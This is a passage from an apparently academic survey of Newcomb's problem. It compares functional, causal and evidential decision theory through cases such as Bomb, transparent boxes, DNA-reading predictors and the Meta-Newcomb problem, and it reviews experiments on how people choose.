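The case is hard for theories like FDT because they should treat the prediction as dependent on the agent, since the predictor reasoned correctly about the agent's own procedure. But once the agent has calculated the prediction, the agent treats it like any other mathematical result and holds it fixed in step 3. Something similar happens under EDT when a chooser learns which group she belongs to. EDT's defenders can accept the switch because her act has stopped being evidence. FDT's defenders can't accept it so easily, because calculating a prediction doesn't change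 how the predictor arrived at it. Demski acknowledges that simple formal versions of FDT-like theories fail here. The *Agent Simulates Predictor* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, lists later posts on whether the case is fair and whether an agent could escape it by choosing a policy.

### Objections that a better account would not remove

MacAskill says that major work on subjunctive dependence might overcome his objections about Scots, small steps and calculators. He does not think it would help with Bomb, his most famous case, where FDT recommends an act that the chooser can see will kill her. The predictor in Bomb ran a simulation of her, so the subjunctive dependence is not in doubt.

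In a similar case that Schwarz calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born. He values even a miserable existence, so FDT recommends that he have children.

Suppose a miserable life is worth 80 to him, a happy one 100 and never existing 0. Let f be the probability that his father's choice came from the same procedure as his own. Under FDT, having children is worth 80 and not having them is worth (1 − f) × 100, so he should have them as long as f is above 0.2. A follower of CDT in his position would not have children, and his life would be worth 100.

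The father wasn't predicting anything, but his choice depends on the decision procedure in the same way a simulation's output would, so a clearer definition of subjunctive dependence would not change the result. A defender of FDT has to explain why the son, who already knows he exists, should still give weight to the possibility that he might not have existed.

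## When does it pay to commit in advance, and does that settle what to choose?

A defender of FDT could tell the man in Procreation to follow the policy he would have chosen before he knew whether he existed. People often defend one-boxing similarly, by arguing that anyone about to face a good predictor would be glad to bind herself to take one box. Whether that commitment is worth making depends on how the predictor works and when she makes it. Even if it would have been worth making, someone who never made it has to decide whether to act as if she had.

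### Before and after the predictor has its information

In Newcomb's problem, the chooser may be able to influence the prediction until the predictor obtains the last piece of information it will use, but not afterwards. A follower of CDT who would take both boxes after that point can therefore have good reason to commit beforehand to taking only one.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent who can sign a contract before choosing. If she follows CDT, she knows she will favour taking both boxes, and she signs only if the predictor has not yet made its prediction. Suppose the contract binds her to take one box and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Signing early enough raises her expected payoff from $101,000 to $900,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the contract. If she signs too late, she loses the $1,000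 in the transparent box.

The method of prediction determines both the deadline and what she has to change before it.

| Method | Her influence ends when | What leads the predictor to fill the box |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | it scans her | a resolve to take one box that lasts until she chooses |
| Group statistics | it reads which group she is in | membership of a group that mostly takes one box |
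| Past choices | she makes the last choice it will look at | a record of the right earlier choices |

If the predictor uses a simulation, the chooser has to commit before she is scanned, even if the simulation runs much later, because the scan captures only commitments she has already made. After the scan, she can affect the prediction only if she is the copy. A resolution she would abandon in front of the boxes doesn't help, because the simulation would abandon it too.

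In the example of countries A and B, the predictor looks only at the agent's passport and fills the box for everyone from A and nobody from B. Moving from B to A before the prediction is worth $1,000,000 to her, but a vow to take one box is worth nothing. Once she has moved, CDT recommends taking both boxes, which gives her $1,001,000. A vow could help if the predictor had not yet measured how often her group one-boxes. Suppose it surveys all N members and fills the box with a probability equal to the share who one-box. One more one-boxer raises that probability by 1/N, which is worth $1,000,000/N to her. This exceeds the $1,000 she gives up by taking one box only if the group has fewer than 1,000 members.

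An agent who wants to influence a predictor that uses past choices has to start early. Suppose the predictor fills the box if she returned a shop's extra change on at least two of three occasions. Once she has kept the money twice, no resolution can help her. A resolution about boxes would not have helped at any time, because the prediction depends only on what she did with the change. According to CDT, she should return the money and later take both boxes. A commitment to one-boxing helps only if her record includes earlier choices between one box and two, as in repeated play.

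Under CDT, then, binding herself to take one box makes sense only if the predictor examines that decision or earlier decisions of the same kind. With other predictors, she does better by acquiring whatever sign they look for and then taking both boxes.

She can't avoid the deadline by choosing a policy instead of a single act. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* proves that, in its formal version of CDT, fixing all of one's future acts at once has the same value as fixing them one at a time. Under CDT, a policy does better than an act only if she adopts it, or imagines adopting it, at a time when it could still affect the prediction.

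### A predictor that reads DNA at birth

Sometimes the prediction is made before a person can commit to anything. Cooper and colleagues, for example, describe a predictor that reads people's genes at birth. Suppose, for illustration, that half the population carries a certain gene variant, and that 90 per cent of carriers take one box but only 10 per cent of other people do. The predictor fills the box for carriers. At twenty, a woman who doesn't know whether she is a carrier gets the chance to commit to a choice.

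Under CDT, the box is full with probability 0.5 whatever she signs, so committing to one box is worth $500,000 and committing to both is worth $501,000. Under EDT, what she signs is evidence about her genes. If that evidence is as strong as the evidence from her actual choice would be, committing to one box is worth $900,000 and committing to both is worth $101,000.

The ex ante optimal policy is therefore one-boxing in the evidential sense and two-boxing in the causal sense. Cooper and colleagues, who use the evidential sense, note that the causal answer also depends on the moment from which one judges. If an agent could choose her genes before her own birth, CDT too would favour making herself a one-boxer. But nobody is ever in that position, so it's hard to see why it should guide a living person who follows CDT.

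The two senses differ much as what a parent hopes for differs from what a parent should teach. MacAskill writes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that if long-dead predictors had filled the boxes and he did not know what was in them, he would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT. If the predictor reads DNA, a parent would be pleased to learn that a daughter takes one box, because she probably carries the variant. But teaching her to take one box would not change her genes and would cost her $1,000. A commenter made a similar objection to another of MacAskill's examples, in which his daughter might have a gene for cancer, pointing out that once she is born, her decision theory cannot affect whether she has the gene.

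### Acting on a commitment that nobody made

Suppose the predictor did simulate her, and she would have gained by committing herself before the scan but never thought of it. David Gauthier argued that the value of a disposition carries over to the acts that express it. He applied his ideas to Newcomb's predictor in a 1989 paper. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) says he builds on that paper and several others, and sometimes departs from them. As Parfit (2001) describes the view, if being trustworthy is in our interests, it is rational to keep our promises even when we know that keeping them will be worse for us. By the same reasoning, if being a one-boxer is in her interests, it is rational for her to take one box.

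Parfit rejects this step, arguing that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still be irrational to act on it. He also objects that different dispositions can serve us at different times. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the disposition to take one box is useful until the scan, after which it is more useful to be disposed to take both.

The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* defends the same position with two characters, Irene, who takes one box, and Rachel, who takes both. Rachel envies Irene's disposition but not her choice. She wishes she could have had that disposition when the predictor examined her and then taken both boxes. That combination is nearly impossible if the predictor runs a faithful simulation, but quite ordinary if it predicts from nationality, since any two-boxer from a one-boxing country has it.

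Schwarz adds that a demon could instead give the million to people it believes are disposed to take both boxes. He sees no important difference between that case and the original, which suggests that which disposition gets rewarded depends on the demon and doesn't show which acts are rational. By contrast, Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a repaired version of Gauthier's theory. Fisher accepts that intuitions about cases do not favour his theory over CDT, but argues that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality. Hoefer, Viger and Viger would question whether the disposition and the act can be judged separately, because they think a rational person's decision must cohere with her earlier states of mind.

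Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) rejects one defence of the standard theories. The defence holds that bad results that occur only when people can't bind themselves don't count against a theory, and show only that the ability to bind oneself is useful. Meacham replies that someone who can bind herself has extra options, and so faces a different decision problem. A theory that gives bad advice to someone without those options isn't excused because she would have done well with them.

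He also describes a rule that gives people the benefits of binding without the ability to bind. Let π be a policy, which says what to do in every situation that might arise, and let P₀ be the beliefs she had at the start. His "cohesive" decision theory ranks policies by

C(π) = Σ P₀(s | π) × u(π, s),

and tells her to do whatever the best policy prescribes for her present situation. She still uses what she has learned, since the policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but she does not use it to change the weights in the sum. The formula as written is the evidential version. In the causal version, the weights reflect only what the policy could bring about. With the DNA-reading predictor, the evidential version recommends one box and the causal version both.

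A natural objection is that an agent should rely on her current beliefs. Meacham replies that this objection assumes the standard theories are right about what is reasonable. He has more trouble saying which beliefs count as her starting ones. Using her first beliefs as an infant seems arbitrary, so he prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence.

Demski argues in his comments on MacAskill's critique that if followers of CDT and EDT could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would in many cases choose FDT, whereas followers of FDT would keep theirs. This is plausible when the predictor will simulate them, but it does not hold for every method of prediction. With the DNA-reading predictor, a follower of CDT has no reason to switch, since FDT also recommends taking both boxes. A follower of EDT would regard switching to FDT as bad news about her genes.

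### When she can see the million

The dispute is sharper if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and puts $1 million in the second box if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. Suppose also that she does see the million.

CDT and EDT both tell her to take both boxes. Taking one would be no evidence about contents that she can already see, so under EDT she has nothing to gain by it. But the predictor usually foresees this, so followers of either theory expect

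0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

If a chooser binds herself beforehand to take one box whenever the million is there, and takes both when it isn't, she expects

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which gives these two results, says that followers of either theory would make this commitment if they could, though followers of CDT would do so only if it came early enough to affect the prediction. An agent who never made the commitment but acts as if she had is "updateless". Choosing a policy after looking would not have the same effect, because she would already be assuming that the million is there. On this account, FDT combines updatelessness with a different idea of what an act can influence.

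FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 if the predictor simulated her, but taking both boxes if it only read her passport, because then whether the million is there does not depend on what her decision procedure outputs. CDT can recommend taking one box if the predictor tested her by showing a simulation of her a full box, because she may be that simulation.

Transparent boxes also affect the argument that one-boxers end up richer, because EDT now leaves its followers poor, just as CDT does in the standard problem. Meacham reports a similar case from Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees play the Red Sox at baseball ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because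 that pays more if she is going to win and costs less if she is going to lose. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while a follower of CDT, who always bets on the Yankees, can expect to gain $7.

A follower of EDT could avoid both losses by binding herself before she looked or listened, but a follower of CDT could not do the same if the predictor had made its prediction before she was born. Meacham concludes that the argument from riches favours EDT over CDT only if we excuse losses that binding would have prevented, which he thinks we shouldn't do.

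### Bomb

MacAskill designed Bomb to show what can happen when people act on policies. A woman must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but may contain a bomb that would burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right, and nothing there if it expected her to take Left. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In a note she finds, the predictor says that it expected her to take Right and that the bomb is in Left. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her choices again.

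Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take Left, because if her procedure's output were Left, the simulation would also have taken Left and there would be no bomb. He argues that FDT therefore violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a person who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff.

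The usual reply is to judge the policy over all the cases she might have faced. Let D be the sum of money she would consider as bad to lose as her life. A policy of always taking Left kills her once in 10²⁴ cases, at an average cost of D/10²⁴, while a policy of always taking Right costs $100. Judged in advance, Left is better unless D is more than $10²⁶. Demski compares someone who objects to burning to a gambler who complains about a sensible bet after losing it, when the chance of losing was one in a trillion trillion. An employee of the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked compares MacAskill to someone who calls airline passengers foolish because their plane crashed.

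These comparisons support the policy better than they support the act. The passengers did not know about the crash when they boarded, and the gambler has no further choice to make. The woman in Bomb knows about the explosion and can still avoid it.

Other commenters object that Guaranteed Payoffs has drawbacks too. In a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if he predicts that the man will pay him $1,000 in town. Once in town, the man is already safe, so paying would only lose him $1,000. Someone who follows the principle would keep the money, so an accurate driver would leave him in the desert. MacAskill answers that we can use CDT to judge people as well as acts, so the man has good reason to become the sort of person who pays, even though paying is not the right act. This answer is consistent and close to Parfit's reply to Gauthier, but a man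 who hasn't committed to paying would still be left in the desert.

One commenter suspects that Bomb is persuasive partly because people have trouble thinking about tiny chances of disaster, and proposes replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. If the predictor is wrong one time in a hundred, always taking Left costs $10 on average and always taking Right costs $100. But someone who sees the fine attached to Left would lose $1,000 by taking Left and only $100 by taking Right, so the better policy still conflicts with the better act.

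### Bomb with a predictor that uses group statistics

Suppose the predictor never simulated her, and put the bomb in Left because most people from her country take Right. Committing to Left would not have changed her nationality, so the bomb would still have been there and she would have burned. FDT therefore recommends paying the $100, as CDT and EDT do, and the reply about policies gives a follower of FDT no reason to do otherwise.

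The evidential version of that reply still works in principle. Before she knew anything about her country, being a Left-taker would have been evidence that she came from a country of Left-takers, and so that there would be no bomb. But predictions based on group statistics could hardly have an error rate as low as one in a trillion trillion. If they were 90% accurate, always taking Left would carry a one-in-ten chance of death, and she would rather always pay the $100 if she valued her life at more than $1,000.

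### What did the simulation see?

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulation saw a bomb. One commenter on his critique points out that the answer matters even to people who judge by policies. The table shows what she loses under each of three policies.

| Policy | If the simulation saw an empty Left box | If the simulation saw a bomb in Left |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | death, once in 10²⁴ cases | death, once in 10²⁴ cases |
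| Take Left unless it holds a bomb | $100, once in 10²⁴ cases | $100, almost always |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulation saw an empty box, she should take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. This policy almost never costs her anything and never kills her. If she finds a bomb, the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, and even someone who judges by policies would pay the $100 to take Right. FDT's alarming advice to take Left despite the bomb arises only if the simulation, like her, saw a bomb and read the note.

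In that case she may be the simulation. Another commenter argues that she almost certainly is, but this is true only if she expects to take Left. The real person would then see a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, whereas the simulation always sees one. If she is the simulation and takes Right, the predictor will plant a bomb, and the real person, who also expects to take Left, will do so and die. CDT therefore recommends Left, provided that she cares about the real person. If she expects to take Right, the real person sees a bomb almost as often as the simulation does, so she has about an even chance of being either. Taking Left would then risk a horrible death, at about even odds, to save someone else $100, so CDT recommends Right. Bomb therefore has two policies that a follower of CDT could stick to, as does the problem in which the predictor follows a majority of its simulations.

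A woman who cares only about herself would take Right in either case, because by taking Left she would gain nothing if she is the simulation and burn if she is real. A commenter replied that, before opening her eyes, even she would have committed to taking Left. The commenter who had raised the selfish case agreed, but did not know how to answer someone who says she made no such commitment.

The possibility of being the simulation also makes it harder to apply Guaranteed Payoffs, which covers only people who are certain of the outcomes of their acts. If the simulation saw the same bomb and felt the same certainty, it was mistaken, and she has no better grounds for her own certainty. MacAskill's objection is therefore strongest when the predictor worked through her reasons on paper, including how she would respond to the note, without creating anyone who could have her experiences. She can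 then be sure that she and the bomb are real. Her choice and the prediction still depend on the same reasoning, so FDT still recommends Left.

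## What does the predictor's record of success show, and what if the method is unknown?

The woman in Bomb knows how her predictor worked and how rarely it fails, but the chooser in Nozick's story knows only that hers has often been right, including about some of her own choices. She has to judge the predictor's accuracy from this record and, if its method matters to her choice, guess how it works.

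### What a high score can hide

If 950 of 1,000 players take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right 95 per cent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Another predictor could get the same score by filling the box for all 50 one-boxers and mistakenly filling it for 50 of the two-boxers. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), taking both boxes is better by $1,000 given the first record, while taking one is better by about $946,000 given the second.

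Neal reports that Isaac Levi raised this difficulty in 1975. Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that the predictor is right about most people. This leaves R1 and R2 unspecified, so he argued that the problem has no determinate solution. Stalnaker's initial thought that a predictor could do well by always expecting two-boxing also relied on R1 and R2 being unspecified.

Neal answers Levi that it is natural to require the same high accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, since this measures the predictor's skill however many people make each choice. That settles how to state the problem, but someone told only the predictor's overall score must still work out what it implies about R1 and R2. Let e be the predictor's overall error rate and m the share of people who make the less common choice. If e is smaller than m, then R1 + R2 − 1 is at least 1 − e/m. If people divide evenly, as Nozick thought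 they nearly do, a score of 95 per cent means that R1 + R2 − 1 is at least 0.9. If only 5 per cent take one box, the same score allows it to be 0. Levi's difficulty is therefore serious only if one of the choices is rare.

Even someone who knows R1 and R2 separately may find EDT's advice hard to accept. Neal considers a predictor that is right about 20 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers. EDT recommends taking one box, which has an expected value $99,000 higher, because the chance of a million is 0.2 for one-boxers and 0.1 for two-boxers. But the chooser has to leave $1,000 behind while believing that the opaque box is probably empty. Neal supposes that some supporters of EDT would do this, but doubts that all of them would.

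### Does the problem have two readings?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that the problem is ambiguous in a more basic way. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who told him he would take only the opaque box, seeing no point in fighting a godlike being. On the reading they call "Fearful", the algorithm fixes how likely each prediction is given each choice, and the player decides how likely she is to choose one box or two:

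P(choice and prediction) = P(prediction | choice) × P(choice).

On the reading they call "Realist", the player chooses independently of the prediction:

P(choice and prediction) = P(prediction) × P(choice).

Taking one box is better under the first formula if the algorithm is accurate enough, while taking both is better under the second at any accuracy. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the two recommendations belong to different games, so principles of rational choice do not conflict. They also call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. It is irrelevant to their diagnosis, because the two formulas differ at any accuracy above chance, but a Fearful player still needs to know the accuracy before she can choose.

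Neal replies that the Realist formula removes the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. If choice and prediction are independent, R1 + R2 is exactly 1, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. He adds that a choice can be correlated with a prediction without causing it. CDT allows for the correlation but does not use it to compare acts.

The reply is convincing, because one set of probabilities can produce both recommendations. Suppose half of all people take one box, and the predictor is right about 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers. Someone applying EDT uses the fact that the opaque box is full for 90 per cent of one-boxers and 10 per cent of two-boxers. Someone applying CDT with no other information uses the fact that the opaque box is full in half of all games. The theories differ over which of these facts should guide the choice.

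### From a record to a method

A follower of EDT can use the record without knowing how the predictions were made, as long as nothing she knows sets her apart from earlier players. Under CDT and FDT, the method matters, and the record gives indirect evidence about it because some methods would be very unlikely to succeed so often.

Suppose the predictor has been right in all of 100 games, and the players included many one-boxers and many two-boxers. The group method in Neal's two-group example has an accuracy of at most 0.77 when it is equally accurate for both kinds of player. It would produce such a record with probability 0.77¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in a trillion, while a simulator with an accuracy of 0.99 would produce it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. By Bayes' rule, the record multiplies the odds in favour of the simulator by about 80 billion. Even if the chooser had thought the group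 method a billion times more probable than the simulator before seeing the record, she should now favour the simulator by about 80 to 1.

The comparison is much less decisive against a better group method. A group method with an accuracy of 0.95 would produce 100 successes with probability 0.006, so the odds would shift by a factor of only about 60. With an accuracy of 0.98, the factor would be below three. A simple questionnaire might also do as well as a simulator if all the players had settled views.

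A hundred successes also don't establish near-perfect accuracy. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.97 would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a run. To rule out accuracies below 0.9999 by the same standard, the chooser would need to see about 30,000 successes in a row. Neal's claim that only simulation could be that accurate therefore helps her little after 100 games.

A predictor's failures can be just as informative as its successes. A score of 77 out of 100 is more than 10²² times as likely from a predictor with an accuracy of 0.77 as from one with an accuracy of 0.99. This score practically rules out a very good simulator, but we can't tell from it whether the predictor uses group statistics or a poor simulation that is also right 77 per cent of the time.

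To tell those two apart, she would need the results broken down by the groups the predictor might have used. In Neal's example, one-boxers and two-boxers in the same group are equally likely to find a full box. If a simulation predicted any better than group membership alone, one-boxers would find full boxes more often than two-boxers in the same group.

### Cheating and missing failures

The chooser should also ask whether she can trust the record, because a predictor with a hidden trapdoor, like the one Mackie imagined, could be right every time without predicting anything. According to Neal, the philosopher Phyllis McKay asked in 2004 whether someone in an apparent Newcomb problem might reasonably conclude that her choice influences the earlier prediction. McKay decided that backward causation raised too many new problems and considered cheating instead.

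Selective reporting is even easier. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.77 can report 100 successes after only about 130 games by leaving out its 30 or so failures. In Neal's own scheme for building a group predictor, early subjects hear an entirely made-up record.

The table shows how a perfect record of 100 games would affect someone who starts with the invented probabilities in the second column.

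| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a perfect reported record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group statistics, honest record | 98.9% | 4 in a trillion | almost zero |
| Simulation, honest record | 0.1% | 0.37 | 3.5% |
| Group statistics, failures left out | 0.5% | 1 | 48% |
| Cheating with a trapdoor | 0.5% | 1 | 48% |

The record makes simulation about 35 times as probable as before, but she should still be more than 96 per cent sure that someone is deceiving her. If she had watched every game and inspected the boxes, she could dismiss the last two explanations, and simulation would be the only likely one of the four.

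CDT recommends taking one box in this example, mainly because the predictor might be using the trapdoor to cheat. If the predictor is cheating, her choice determines whether she gets the million, so a probability of cheating above K/M, or 0.001, is enough to justify taking one box. This reason is sound, but it doesn't depend on the predictor's skill at prediction.

### How much suspicion of a simulation is enough?

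Suppose she has ruled out cheating but still doesn't know the method. Let c be her probability that the predictor simulated her. This has the same structure as the case of a predictor that simulates her only some of the time, except that c now measures her ignorance of the method. With halving, s is c/2, and CDT recommends one box when

c > 2K/(M + K).

With the usual sums, c only has to exceed about 0.2 per cent. Neal doesn't discuss this case, because he assumes that she either knows about the simulation or infers it from the predictor's accuracy.

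The threshold rises quickly as the prize shrinks. The last column applies to CDT with thirding. It also applies to FDT if the simulation is exact and any other method would leave the prediction independent of her decision procedure.

| Prize (M) | Threshold for c under CDT, with halving | Threshold for c under CDT with thirding, and under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × K | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 100 × K | 2% | 1% |
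| 10 × K | 18% | 10% |
| 2 × K | 67% | 50% |

A chooser who uses halving and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a simulation should take one box when the prize is the usual $1,000,000, because the expected value is about $4,000 higher than for taking both. If the prize is $10,000, she should take both.

It may seem wrong for such a small doubt to decide the matter, because she can't tell from any data she has whether c is 0.1 or 0.3 per cent, and with halving these values lead to opposite choices. But people who maximise expected value can't ignore a possibility just because it is improbable. If a possibility matters a thousand times as much as the alternative, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is enough to balance the two.

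Neal's requirement that participants be confident of the set-up would exclude the suspicion. This is a reasonable way to define a thought experiment, but a real person who has the suspicion can't get rid of it by stipulation. A smaller prize would test the theories better. With M at ten times K, EDT and CDT still disagree whenever R is above 0.55, and a follower of CDT who uses halving takes one box only if the suspicion reaches 18 per cent.

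The thresholds also depend on the assumptions of the simulation argument. The simulation must have experiences, resemble her closely enough that she can't tell which she is, and care about the real person's winnings. Its choice must also decide what the predictor does, as it would if there were only one simulation. Let f be her probability that a simulation would be conscious, and let v be how much she would value a dollar for the real person if she were the simulation, compared with how much she would value it if she were real. With halving, CDT then recommends one box when

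(c × f/2) × v × M > (1 − c × f/2) × K.

If f and v are both ½, the threshold for c rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent with the usual prize, and from 18 to 67 per cent with a prize of ten times K. Doubts about consciousness or sympathy therefore matter little when the prize is enormous, but they can determine which choice is rational when it is modest.

A further assumption is that c stays the same whichever act she is about to choose. This fails if her choice is evidence about the method. For example, the predictor might simulate only people it finds hard to classify, and those people might take both boxes more often. CDT's advice can then change as she starts to follow it.

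### Not knowing whether the predictor has already acted

Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) introduces a case in which the chooser doesn't know when the predictor acts. It may already have predicted her choice and either filled the box or left it empty. Or it may wait to see what she does, and put the million in the box only if she takes only that box. In roughly half of such cases, the predictor acts before she chooses.

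If she knew only this, she could easily apply CDT. Her choice would have an even chance of determining what is in the box, so taking one box would be better by ½ × M − K, or $499,000. But a Metapredictor also has an excellent record of predicting both her and the predictor. It tells her that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will act after her, or she will take one box and the predictor has already acted.

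A follower of EDT takes one box and expects the million. A follower of CDT has a reason to reverse whichever choice she expects to make. If she expects to take one box, she should infer that the predictor has already acted, so she would gain $1,000 by taking both. If she expects to take both, she should infer that the predictor is waiting to see her choice, so she should take one.

Let x be her current probability of taking both boxes. If she trusts the Metapredictor, x is also her probability that the predictor is waiting. So

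U(one box) − U(both boxes) = x × M − K.

This is zero at x = 0.001, when she is 99.9 per cent sure that she will take one box and has no causal reason to prefer either act. If she became more confident of taking one box, taking both would look better, and if she became less confident, taking one would, so neither certain one-boxing nor certain two-boxing is ratifiable. Causal expected value therefore fails a requirement that Neal quotes from Spencer and Wells, that a decision rule should rely on a quantity only if the agent can identify an act that maximises it and would still know this given that she takes that act.

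Neal examines similar wavering in a problem of Ahmed's called Newcomb insurance. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, the transparent box is empty, and after choosing her boxes the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. Suppose she follows CDT and picks a plan for both steps. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $75 whatever it predicted. Taking both boxes and making the same bet pays $175 if the predictor expected one-boxing, but loses $25 if it expected two-boxing. As she settles on either plan, the other starts to look better.

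Neal illustrates how the chooser might decide by imagining a button that switches her provisional choice and a hidden timer that makes it final. She keeps pressing the button, so her choice is effectively random, with an even chance of one box or two. He argues that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could predict which choice she will end on, even with 80 per cent accuracy.

The Metapredictor's task looks easier, because a follower of CDT near the balance point takes one box 999 times in 1,000. If it always expected her to take one box, it would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but wrong whenever she took both. A predictor that always expects two-boxing fails in the same way, despite its high score. To predict the rare cases too, the Metapredictor would have to foresee how her wavering ends, which on Neal's view probably requires a simulation.

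Bostrom assumes that the player's choice can't affect the box if the predictor has already acted. That is correct if the predictor used group statistics or her past choices. But if it simulates her whenever it acts first, she may be the simulation whose choice decides what goes in the box. If the probability that she is the simulation is s = 0.5, taking one box would be better by $499,500, even if she were certain that the predictor was not waiting for her actual choice. CDT would then recommend taking one box whether the predictor acts before or after her, so she would have no reason to waver.

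## How do people choose when they are told how they were predicted?

Psychologists have offered Newcomb's problem to people, usually for small sums and with a predictor that made no genuine prediction. In some experiments, they told participants how the predictor worked, how accurate it was, or both.

### A program that had analysed their earlier answers

The best-known experiment is in Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Forty people first answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas. They then read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed the pattern of their preferences during the session and predicted their next choice. Box A held 20 points. Box B held 250 points if the program had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. They also read that 92 per cent of people who took only Box B had found the 250 points,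 compared with 17 per cent of people who took both.

This amounts to an R1 of 0.92 and an R2 of 0.83. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 230 points and taking both is worth 62.5. Under CDT, taking both is always better by 20 points. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took one box and 35 per cent took both.

The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. But with these payoffs EDT recommends one box whenever R is above 0.54, so even a much less accurate rule could have made EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

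Shafir and Tversky attribute the one-boxing to a failure to reason through uncertainty, which they call nonconsequential reasoning. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, some people defected when they knew the other player had cooperated and when they knew the other player had defected, but cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice. Similarly, someone might take both boxes if she saw that Box B was full or saw that it was empty, but take only Box B when she can't see inside. Shafir and Tversky also suggest that people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if they could influence something already settled without believing that they can.

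The pattern alone doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. A follower of EDT also takes both boxes when she knows what is in them and only one when she doesn't, because her choice is evidence about the contents only if she doesn't already know them. Calling her choice a failure assumes that she should have followed CDT.

Neal doubts that this was a true Newcomb problem. The stakes were about a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than money, and may not have thought it worth questioning the program's record. The whole session took about 40 minutes, which left little time for deliberation. They also may not have had good reason to apply the stated accuracy to themselves.

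Ahmed raises a different doubt, speculating that participants thought the program had identified what caused their initial inclinations. If so, a participant who noticed her inclination could already infer the prediction, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as in the tickle defence. Neal accepts that this would follow but sees little reason to think that participants understood the program this way. The text mentioned only a pattern of preferences, which could indicate how someone reasons as well as what she is initially inclined to choose.

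A predictor can read people's inclinations more directly. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while hearing about the task and while deciding. From these movements they correctly predicted 73 per cent of the choices before participants made them. How much skill this took depends on how evenly the choices divided.

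### A method, and more questions

Most participants in two older surveys also took one box. The manuscript *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 483 of 652 Scientific American readers chose one box in 1974, as did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Larsson. By contrast, in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 31 per cent favoured one box and 40 per cent favoured both.

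*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new experiments, both using an imaginary game show. The host offers the contestant $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether she will take it, and if it predicted that she would refuse, the show has transferred $1,000,000 to her bank account. The machine has made two million predictions without an error. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing.

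In the first experiment, participants learned nothing about the machine's method, and 84 of 99 refused the $1,000. The second added a sentence to the same story, saying that the machine collects information about contestants before they arrive and bases its predictions on it. Only 31 of 92 refused.

The experimenters added a sentence saying that the prediction rests on ordinary information, but they also changed the recruitment website and the comprehension questions, so any of these changes could have contributed to the drop in one-boxing from 85 to 34 per cent. The questions in the first experiment covered only cases in which the machine was right. Those in the second also covered cases in which it was wrong, which may have reminded participants that the million could be there even if they took the $1,000. The researchers think the new questions mattered more than the added sentence, because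 Shafir and Tversky also told participants that the program used past information, and most of them still took one box. The researchers suspect that people treat very strong correlations as causal, and that thinking about the machine's possible errors makes them less likely to do so.

Both experiments also excluded about 71 per cent of the people recruited, mostly because they did not follow instructions or failed attention checks or comprehension questions. Those who remained in the second experiment had correctly answered harder questions about the boxes, so they may have reasoned differently from those in the first. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of the prediction method on people's choices.

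Participants also said which choice they would prefer to discover they had made if they woke the next morning and had forgotten it. A follower of CDT who trusts the machine should hope to learn that she refused the $1,000, since she would then probably be a millionaire. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 preferred to learn that they had taken it. They may have wanted to approve of their own decision, or doubted that they could learn anything about themselves from the machine's record. Either way, many two-boxers apparently did not reason like defenders of CDT, who accept that one-boxing would be good news but take both boxes anyway.

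### An AI predictor with no stated accuracy

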